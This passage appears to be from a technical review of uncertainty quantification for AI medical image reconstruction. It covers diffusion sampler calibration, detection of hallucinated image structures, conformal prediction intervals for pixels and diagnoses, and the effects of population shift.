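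Some of the overconfidence arises because solvers use the measurements only approximately. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* compared three solvers with reference samples on signals of 64 values. In a test resembling MRI, with Gaussian changes between neighbouring values, the reference samples had a coverage of 91% for a 90% target. Coverage was 0% for DPS and DiffPIR, and 19% for DPnP. Replacing the trained denoiser with an ideal one did not change these figures, so the network did not cause the low coverage. However, the researchers had tuned the solvers for the accuracy of the average image, and tuning for coverage might have given better results.

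Such tuning conflicts with the residual test. *PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared solvers with reference posteriors in four physics problems, including fluid flow through porous ground. Giving the measurements more weight made the samples fit the data better but often made their spread too small, while giving them less weight preserved the spread but could shift the average away from the correct one. Adjusting a sampler until every image passes the residual test may therefore make it overconfident.

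Training on pairs of images and measurements avoids the approximation but does not guarantee correct probabilities. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, tested diffusion models trained this way on MRI and two other problems. They used Mira, a score that is about 0.667 for a model with correct probabilities and lower for an overconfident one. The three models scored between 0.51 and 0.61. Further training with a penalty for wrong coverage widened the spread of their samples by 15% to 58% and brought all three scores within the range that chance variation would produce for a model with correct probabilities. But for MRI, the correction held only when the sampler took 20 steps, as it had in training. With 100 or 500 steps, the retrained model scored worse than the original.

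Remy and colleagues also explain how average coverage can hide errors. If a 50% region contains the truth in 70% of cases for one kind of measurement and in 30% for another, equally common kind, the average is exactly 50%. Even a method that ignores the scan and returns random images from the patient population can achieve the correct average coverage. Regions with a 90% target could contain the truth for none of the 1% of patients with a rare disease and for 90.9% of the rest, and the overall coverage would still be 90%.

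Qiu and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require the true image. It measures how well the samples fit the posterior score, which is computed from the forward operator and the diffusion model's prior. Lower values are better. In CT with 20 viewing angles, DPS and another solver, RED-Diff, had almost the same PSNR (31.5 and 31.3 decibels), but the check gave 2,212 for DPS and 84 for RED-Diff. The check can detect when a solver samples badly from its own posterior, but not when the prior is wrong, because it takes the prior from the same model.

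### When every image contains the same error

Suppose nobody in the training set had the two-pixel lesion. A diffusion model then returns (5, 5) in every run, and so does every network in an ensemble. For a patient with the lesion, the squared error is 32, but the spread across reconstructions is zero. Using different random seeds does not help, because the networks are still trained on the same patients. Drawing 3,000 samples does not help either, because the model gives the lesion zero probability.

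Iagaru and colleagues warn that a hallucination can look like a high-confidence feature if the spread among reconstructions is badly calibrated. Their theorem on concentrated outputs gives one reason. The hallucinations it guarantees occur when the reconstructions are close together, so the spread is small.

Comparing reconstructions is especially unreliable for faint features. *The information content of optical intensity interferometry* (2026) tested a diffusion sampler on simulated telescope data. The sampler's posterior was approximately right about features strong enough to detect, but gave too much probability to the absence of weaker ones. The medical equivalent would be samples that all show healthy tissue where the scan could not have revealed a small lesion.

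Methods can share an error without sharing a learned prior. *Dynamic MRI Reconstruction Via Dual Deep Priors and Low-Rank Plus Sparse Modeling* (2026) reports four runs of its method on one scan, each with a different random start. The four images were very similar, yet some structured artefacts may have remained. All four runs used the same measurements, forward operator and assumptions about the image.

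### Why the maps are bright at edges

A map of pixel spread is often brightest along edges, even where the uncertainty is harmless. If the brightness changes by 100 at the border of a bone and the border's position varies by 0.2 pixels between samples, the spread there is about 20. A faint lesion with a contrast of 10 that appears in one sample out of ten has a spread of only 3. The map therefore draws attention to the outline of the bone, although the lesion matters more to the patient.

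The map also doesn't show which pixels change together. A ten-pixel lesion that is either wholly present or wholly absent in each sample, with a spread of 1.2 in each pixel, produces the same map as ten pixels of independent random texture with the same spread. Adding up the ten values in each sample before computing the spread separates the two cases, because the sum has a spread of 12 for the lesion and only 3.8 for the texture. However, someone has to choose the region first.

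*How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?* (Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues, 2025) compares the anatomy in an ensemble's images. It uses registration, which aligns two images and measures how far structures have moved between them, and segmentation, which outlines the structures. Models with high SSIM and PSNR still produced anatomical measurements that varied widely and were systematically wrong. Comparing the ensemble's images can reveal the variation, but a reference is needed to find the systematic error.

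### Looking for images that differ in meaning

Instead of waiting for a rare lesion to turn up by chance, software can search for it. Morshuis and colleagues start from an existing MRI reconstruction and generate alternatives as follows:

- a network trained to find abnormalities selects boxes where one might be, or a user draws a box;
- the software changes the image so that the network's internal description of each box moves as far as possible from its description of the other images;
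- it limits the total change to a norm of 3, to avoid creating too many false abnormalities;
- it puts the recorded k-space samples back, so every alternative agrees with the data, and repeats the process.

Generating the alternatives takes about 3 seconds per image. Morshuis and colleagues tested sets of three reconstructions on knee scans with the ten most common labelled abnormalities, using a separate detection network in place of radiologists. The detector found a larger share of the abnormalities in these sets than in three samples from either of two diffusion models or in the outputs of three VarNets trained from different seeds. Average precision, which also accounts for false alarms, was similar or better.

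This is good evidence that repeated sampling can miss abnormalities that fit the data, but weaker evidence about how much a radiologist would benefit. For the version with user-drawn boxes, the researchers slightly shifted and resized the correct boxes, which assumes that the user already suspects the right place. The automatic version avoids that assumption, but its network learned from common knee abnormalities and may overlook a rare one.

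The images also do not show how likely each alternative is. Because the software deliberately looks for unusual alternatives, a tear that appears in one of three images does not have a one-in-three chance of being real. An earlier method from the same group, *Segmentation-guided MRI reconstruction for meaningfully diverse reconstructions* (2024), steers the image towards the smallest and largest versions of a structure that the data allow. The paper reports more reliable limits on the structure's size than those from repeated reconstruction. Such limits could help a doctor judge whether a structure has grown, even without a probability for each size.

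### What to do with a warning

A reader who sees a bright area on the map should look at the individual images. If they differ only in the exact position of an edge, the difference probably does not matter. If one shows a torn ligament and another an intact one, the reader should treat whether the ligament is torn as unresolved, even if most of the images agree.

The next step depends on why the reconstructions disagree. If samples from one diffusion model differ, the data may be ambiguous, and Morshuis and colleagues suggest that the clinician could take more measurements. This is easiest while the patient is still in the scanner. If separately trained networks disagree, the patient may be unlike the training patients, and a conventional reconstruction or a full scan is safer than running the same networks again. Other images from the same examination may also resolve the disagreement if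 they come from separate measurements.

A dark map, which means the samples agree, should not change what the doctor would otherwise do. If the symptoms suggest a small stroke and all 29 samples show normal tissue, they may agree only because they share a prior in which such strokes are rare. Engineers can use held-out scans to widen error bars that are too narrow, but a missed stroke would still be absent from every image.

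## Statistical confidence sets for images

Conformal prediction is the standard way to correct error bars with held-out scans. It takes any interval, however crude, and widens it until it contains the true value at a chosen rate. It works with any network and requires no model of the noise or the posterior, but the held-out scans must have reference images and come from patients and scanners like those the network will be used on.

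### Ranking a new patient among 99 others

Suppose a network estimates one number from each scan, such as the brightness of a suspicious spot, and engineers want an error bar that contains the true value for 90% of patients. They set aside 99 scans with reference images, keep them out of the training data, and use them for calibration:

- compute a score for each scan that grows with the error, for example the absolute difference between the estimate and the true value;
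- sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest, q;
- for each new scan, report the estimate ± q.

With n calibration scans and an error rate of α, the position in the sorted list is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here it is 0.9 × 100 = 90.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means the order of the 100 patients (the 99 and the new one) carries no information. This holds if all 100 are independent draws from the same population. If no two scores are equal, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The error bar misses the true value only if the new score is above q. The new score then exceeds at least 90 of the others, so its rank is between 91 and 100. Those are ten of the 100 possible ranks, so the probability of a miss is 10%.

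Without ties, the miss rate always lies between α − 1/(n + 1) and α. For 99 scans, that range is 9% to 10%, and the miss rate is exactly 10%. For other values of n, rounding up can make the miss rate slightly lower than α. With 100 scans, engineers would use the 91st smallest score, and the miss rate would be 10/101, or 9.9%. Ties can lower the rate further but cannot raise it above α.

The 10% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. If one hospital's 99 scans happen to be easy, the error bars will be too short for later patients. The actual miss rate varies across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which falls to about 1 point with 999 scans.

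The error bar above has the same width for every patient. Conformalised quantile regression starts instead from an interval [l, u] that a network or a set of samples has produced for each scan, and uses the score

max(l − z, z − u),

where z is the true value. The score is positive if z lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. For the interval [4, 7], a true value of 8 scores 1 and a true value of 5 scores −1. Engineers again take the 90th smallest score, q, and report [l − q, u + q]. If the original intervals were too wide, q is negative and they shrink. The proof stays the same because it uses only the ranks of the scores.

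### An interval for every pixel

*Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to whole images. The network outputs an estimate for each pixel, with a lower and an upper margin. Calibration multiplies all the margins by one number, λ, and the scaled margins form an interval around each estimate. The user chooses two rates, α and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration images, a new image will on average have at least 1 − α of its true pixel values inside their intervals.

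To find λ, the software starts with very wide intervals and narrows them for as long as

(average share of pixels missed in the calibration images) + √(log(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ α.

The square root is a safety margin for having only n images. With 1,000 images and α = δ = 0.1, it is 3.4 percentage points, so the intervals may miss at most 6.6% of the calibration pixels. With 99 images, the margin is 10.8 points and no λ meets the condition. The number of images matters here, not the number of pixels, because errors within one image tend to occur together. (In their experiments, Angelopoulos and colleagues used tighter bounds that waste less data.)

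They compared four ways of producing the initial margins, and quantile regression consistently gave the best results. It trains the network with the pinball loss, which for a true value x and an output x̂ is

q(x − x̂) if x is above x̂, and (1 − q)(x̂ − x) otherwise.

With q = 0.95, the loss penalizes an output that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is smallest when the output is the 95th percentile of the possible values. If 10% of patients have the two-pixel lesion, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the first pixel are 5 and 9, and the interval includes the values for both healthy tissue and the lesion. If only 1% have it, both percentiles are 5. Calibration would not widen this interval, because it already contains the true value for 99% of patients.

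A single λ also stretches the easy and difficult parts of an image by the same factor. In *QUTCC*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one U-Net that takes the percentile as an input. Calibration adjusts the percentiles given to the network instead of scaling its outputs, so each pixel's interval widens by a different amount. For MRI, reaching 90% coverage meant using the 3.8th and 95.7th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. For microscope images with simulated Poisson noise, which grows with brightness, the percentiles had to be set almost to 0 and 100, which means the network's uncalibrated percentile estimates were far from correct.

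Risk control also works with diffusion models. *How to Trust Your Diffusion Model* (Teneggi, Tivnan and colleagues, 2023) takes each pixel's range of values from repeated samples and adjusts it using calibration images. The method, K-RCPS, sorts the pixels into K groups and adjusts each group separately to keep the average range narrow. It can calibrate the ranges to contain either the model's next sample or the true image. Covering the true image is harder but more useful, because samples from a wrong prior can match one another without matching the true image.

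Ye and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks, with a 90% target and pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. They gave the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues the same network design as QUTCC, and used K-RCPS with two groups of pixels. The table shows the average width of the intervals.

| Method | MRI | Phase microscopy | Gaussian noise | Poisson noise | Real microscope noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
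| Angelopoulos and colleagues | 0.1096 | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.038 |
| K-RCPS | 0.1084 | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.038 |
| QUTCC | 0.1083 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Ten separately trained networks, calibrated | 0.1055 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.025 |

For MRI, QUTCC shortened the intervals by only about 1%. In a separate comparison, its advantage over the single-λ method was 0.45% at an acceleration factor of 4 and 2.8% at a factor of 16. The 15% gain for Poisson noise arose partly because the competing methods' intervals were wider than necessary, missing about 5% of the pixels when the target allowed 10%. The ten networks gave the shortest intervals in four of the five tasks, but took about ten times as long to train.

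Intervals that are short overall help detect hallucinations only if they are wide where the reconstruction is wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues show an accelerated knee scan with wide intervals around a false feature in the reconstruction. Ye and colleagues show several similar MRI examples, including one in which QUTCC and the older method both added a feature absent from the reference image and both gave wide intervals there. These few selected examples cannot show how often hallucinations have narrow intervals. Ye and colleagues warn that the predicted uncertainty may be low where the network is wrong, for instance on rare events or unfamiliar data.

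### CHEM: scoring the errors beyond the interval

A false structure spreads over many pixels, and each pixel's error may be small enough to stay inside its interval. Li and colleagues therefore calibrate intervals for wavelet or shearlet coefficients in their Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric (CHEM), published in December 2025. A wavelet coefficient measures how strongly a small ripple of a certain size is present at a certain place. Shearlets are similar but long, thin and directional, so they suit edges and filaments. A false strand that covers dozens of pixels may appear as a large error in only a few coefficients, which makes it easier to detect.

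The calculation has four steps:

- convert the network's outputs and the true images into coefficients;
- use calibration images to find a radius R_j for each coefficient j, so that the true value t_j lies within R_j of the network's value p_j in at least 99% of cases;
- for each test image, compute the excess error min{max(|p_j − t_j| − R_j, 0), θ};
- average the excess over all coefficients and test images.

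The cap θ, which Li and colleagues set to 1, keeps a single coefficient from dominating the average. Suppose the network's value is 0.8 and the radius is 0.3. If the true value is 0.6, the error is 0.2, which is within the radius, so the excess is zero. If the true value is 0.1, the error is 0.7 and the excess is 0.4.

Computing the score requires the true image, because the formula contains t_j. CHEM can therefore evaluate models on test data but cannot detect a hallucination in a new patient's scan. The software can still compute the radii for that scan, but they show only where an error could be large.

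Li and colleagues prove that concentrated errors are easier to detect. If a false structure of norm ‖h‖ involves s coefficients, at least one of them has size at least ‖h‖/√s. For a structure of norm 1, this bound is 0.5 if s = 4 but only 0.1 if s = 100. When the bound exceeds the radius, the probability of missing the structure falls exponentially with the square of the difference between them. The proof assumes that the rest of the network's error behaves like random noise without extreme values.

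Calibrating the radii separately for each network can give a better score to a network that hallucinates more often. Suppose the radius is the same for every image, and a network makes an error of 1 in some coefficient in 2% of images and no error in the rest. Its 99% radius is then 1, and its excess is always zero. Another network that makes the same error in 0.5% of images has a radius of zero and an average excess of 0.005, so it scores worse. Radii that vary with the image, which CHEM allows, may reduce this problem, but anyone comparing networks should look at their radii as well as their scores.

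In tests on 2,232 galaxy images, CHEM detected the U-Net's false textures. The researchers also varied the blur slightly, as a change of telescope might. Under these variations, the U-Net and SUNet hallucinated less, as measured by CHEM, when trained on absolute error. The choice of wavelets or shearlets changed the scores, but Learnlets and SUNet were more stable than the U-Net with either.

Li and colleagues tested existing methods that enlarge photographs fourfold. Diffusion posterior sampling had the lowest average squared error, but some of its images had very high CHEM scores. RAM, a general-purpose restoration network, had a higher squared error but was among the methods with the lowest CHEM scores. In one enlarged photograph, CHEM marked a false blob, a line running in the wrong direction and a nonexistent black and white triangle.

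The photograph results are based on 50 test patches and 200 calibration patches, which came from only 50 photographs and so were not independent. With so few calibration patches, a 99% radius depends on the one or two largest errors.

Li and colleagues also compared CHEM's maps, on one galaxy image, with the null-space hallucination map of Bhadra and colleagues and with a map of the widths of calibrated pixel intervals. CHEM's signal covered the equivalent of about 2% of the image, compared with 46% for the null-space map and 98% for the interval-width map. Part of this difference arises because CHEM sets every error within the radius to zero. When each map marks its top 1% of pixels, CHEM shares 11% to 23% of them with the interval-width map, depending on the wavelet, and 6% to 10% with the null-space map. Random marking would give about 1%. The maps therefore agree more than chance but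 mostly mark different pixels, and without labelled hallucinations nobody can tell which map is right.

### An interval for a diagnosis

A doctor usually wants to know whether a ligament or cartilage is torn, which no single pixel or wavelet coefficient can show. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2024) therefore puts the interval around the output of a program that performs the medical task. In its example, a classifier scores a knee image from 0 to 1 for a torn meniscus, a cartilage pad in the knee. The interval is meant to contain the score the classifier would give the full-quality image.

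For each fast scan, a generative network draws 32 possible images and the classifier scores every one. For an error rate of 5%, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these scores form the initial interval, and conformalised quantile regression then corrects it. The interval is wide if some samples show a torn meniscus and others an intact one, and narrow if the samples differ only in harmless texture.

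The interval describes only the uncertainty that the fast scan adds. If the classifier would overlook a meniscus tear even in the full-quality image, a narrow interval around a low score is correct even though the tear is there. The interval also contains no information about false structures that the classifier ignores.

Wen and colleagues tested the intervals on 2,188 slices from 100 knee scans, randomly dividing the slices into calibration and test sets 10,000 times. At an acceleration factor of 8, average coverage was very close to the 95% target. However, because they divided the data by slice, slices of the same knee could appear in both sets. A new patient would have no slices in the calibration set, so the new slices would not be exchangeable with those used for calibration, and coverage may vary more for new patients than in this test. Using one score per patient, such as the worst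 error across that patient's slices, would avoid the problem but leave only 100 scores for calibration and testing.

### Measuring until the interval is narrow enough

An interval that adapts to the scan can also be used to decide how much data to collect. Wen and colleagues simulated a scanner that starts with one sixteenth of the data and computes the interval. It then increases the amount to an eighth, a quarter, a half and finally a full scan, stopping early if the interval is narrower than 0.1. They set the error rate to 1%, calibrated the method on 92 knees and tested the protocol on eight others, four of which had a torn meniscus.

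| Type of interval | Average acceleration | Coverage | Average worst error of the interval's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width for every scan | 2.0 | 99.1% | 0.032 |
| Scaled by the spread of the samples | 5.2 | 99.2% | 0.020 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 6.8 | 98.7% | 0.044 |

At an average acceleration of 6.8, the scanner collected about 15% of the full data, less than a third of what fixed-width intervals required. The fastest method also had the largest midpoint errors. Eight knees are too few to confirm an error rate of 1%, and Wen and colleagues describe the protocol as preliminary and not ready for clinical use.

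The stopping rule also breaks the guarantee. Suppose that after the first round, half of the patients have narrow intervals with 80% coverage and half have wide intervals with 100% coverage. Average coverage is 90%, as intended. But the scanner stops for the patients with narrow intervals, so their coverage stays at 80%. If the others end up with 90% coverage after the next round, overall coverage is 85%.

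A year later, the same team fixed this problem in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025). They calibrate all rounds together, so that for at least 90% of patients every round's interval contains the target. The interval therefore has at least 90% coverage whichever round the scanner stops at. In their tests, the new protocol met the coverage target that the original missed, but it had to collect more data.

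The method behind the repair handles any set of targets, such as several diagnoses from one image. It works as follows:

- for each target, use a separate tuning set to convert errors into percentiles, so that all targets have the same scale;
- give each calibration patient the highest of these percentiles as a single score;
- apply the usual conformal rule to those scores to get a threshold;
- extend each target's interval to that percentile of its own errors.

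A patient whose errors for three diagnoses are at the 60th, 85th and 97th percentiles gets a score of 0.97, the highest of the three. If the 90th smallest of 99 such scores is 0.96, every interval extends to the 96th percentile of its target's errors. By the rank argument, all the intervals then contain their targets at once for at least 90% of patients. The method is called minimax because, with unlimited data, it minimizes the maximum coverage of any single target. This prevents one diagnosis from having a needlessly wide interval.

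If errors were independent, five targets would each need 97.9% coverage (0.9^{1/5}) to reach 90% joint coverage. Errors in one patient's scan are usually related, so lower individual coverage is enough. In a test with five knee abnormalities at an acceleration factor of 8, a method that assumes independence reached 93.4% joint coverage when set to achieve 90%, while the minimax method reached 90.0%. In the staged scan, requiring narrow intervals for more abnormalities reduced the acceleration.

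Wen and colleagues also use the approach to bound PSNR, SSIM and two other quality scores for a new reconstruction without its reference image. Such a bound could reveal a scan that has gone badly wrong, but it would do little to reveal a small false lesion, which would barely change the true scores.

### Coverage on average

At 90% pixelwise coverage, an image of 256 by 256 pixels has on average about 6,554 pixels whose true values lie outside their intervals. A round lesion 20 pixels wide covers about 314 pixels, so it can lie entirely outside the intervals and account for only a twentieth of the permitted misses. Raising the target to 99% still leaves 655 pixels, enough for two such lesions. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that intervals can meet the coverage guarantee while systematically missing the most difficult pixels. They therefore recommend checking the miss rate separately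 for narrow and wide intervals.

To require every pixel to be inside its interval at once, engineers could score each image by its largest scaled error. A single badly predicted pixel would then widen all the intervals. Even correct intervals also contain unrealistic images. In the two-pixel example, the intervals [5, 9] and [1, 5] contain both possible patients, but they also contain (9, 5), whose sum is 14, although the scanner measured 10.

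As with the regions drawn around samples, intervals can have correct average coverage and still miss the true value for every patient with a disease. Suppose that 5% of patients have the two-pixel lesion and the network returns the posterior average, which is 5.2 for the first pixel. The error is 0.2 for healthy patients and 3.8 for those with the lesion. In about 97% of calibration sets, at most nine of the 99 patients have the lesion, so the 90th smallest error is 0.2 and the interval is [5.0, 5.4]. This interval contains the true value for 95% of patients, which exceeds the target, but for none of those with the lesion.

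Wen and colleagues note that guaranteeing coverage for each individual measurement is generally impossible. Calibration scans show how often errors occurred in other people, and without further assumptions, a patient with slightly different data could have any error rate. Guarantees for groups are possible if each group has its own calibration scans, so a hospital could calibrate separately by age group or scanner. A CT method by Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam (2025) adapts the intervals to each patient's organs.

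For a 10% error rate, a group needs at least nine calibration scans, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the list. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, finding nine cases takes about 9,000 scans. The hospital also doesn't know whether a new patient has the disease, so it has to use the wider interval for everyone. In the two-pixel example, calibrating on patients with the lesion gives 5.2 ± 3.8, or [1.4, 9.0]. This interval covers them all. It is the same for every patient, as it should be, because the scan cannot distinguish the sick from the healthy.

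### When the patients or scanners change

The rank argument fails if new patients come from a different population than the calibration patients. If engineers use the interval [5.0, 5.4] at the clinic from the earlier examples, where half the patients have the lesion, its coverage drops from 95% to 50%.

The most direct repair is to recalibrate with full scans from the new clinic. Where that is impractical, Wen and colleagues point to three statistical approaches:

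- Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) give more weight to calibration cases whose inputs are common in the new population;
- Barber and colleagues (2023) choose weights in advance, for example favouring recent scans, and limit how much coverage a remaining difference can cost;
- Cauchois and colleagues (2024) widen the intervals enough for any population within a chosen distance of the original one.

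Weighting by inputs would not help the two-pixel clinic, because the readings are the same in both places and every calibration patient would keep the same weight. The method assumes that patients with the same data have the same mix of true images everywhere, which is false if a disease is more common in one place and invisible in the scan.

Widening the intervals works for small differences between the calibration population and the new one. If no event's probability differs by more than four percentage points between the two, engineers can calibrate for a 6% miss rate and guarantee at most 10% in the new population. At the clinic, the share of patients with the lesion differs by 45 points, so this rule can't guarantee a 10% miss rate with any finite interval.

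Ye and colleagues mention recent attempts to calibrate without paired reference images, which would let a clinic use its ordinary fast scans. But those scans contain no information about the null space, so any estimate of the error there must rely on assumptions or on data from other patients.

A hospital can also watch for a change by making full scans of a random sample of patients and counting how often their true values fall outside the intervals. With a 10% target, 100 such scans should give about ten misses. Twenty or more would occur by chance in only about one in 500 such checks, so the hospital should stop relying on the intervals and recalibrate them. A change that affects only a rare disease would add too few misses for this check to detect.
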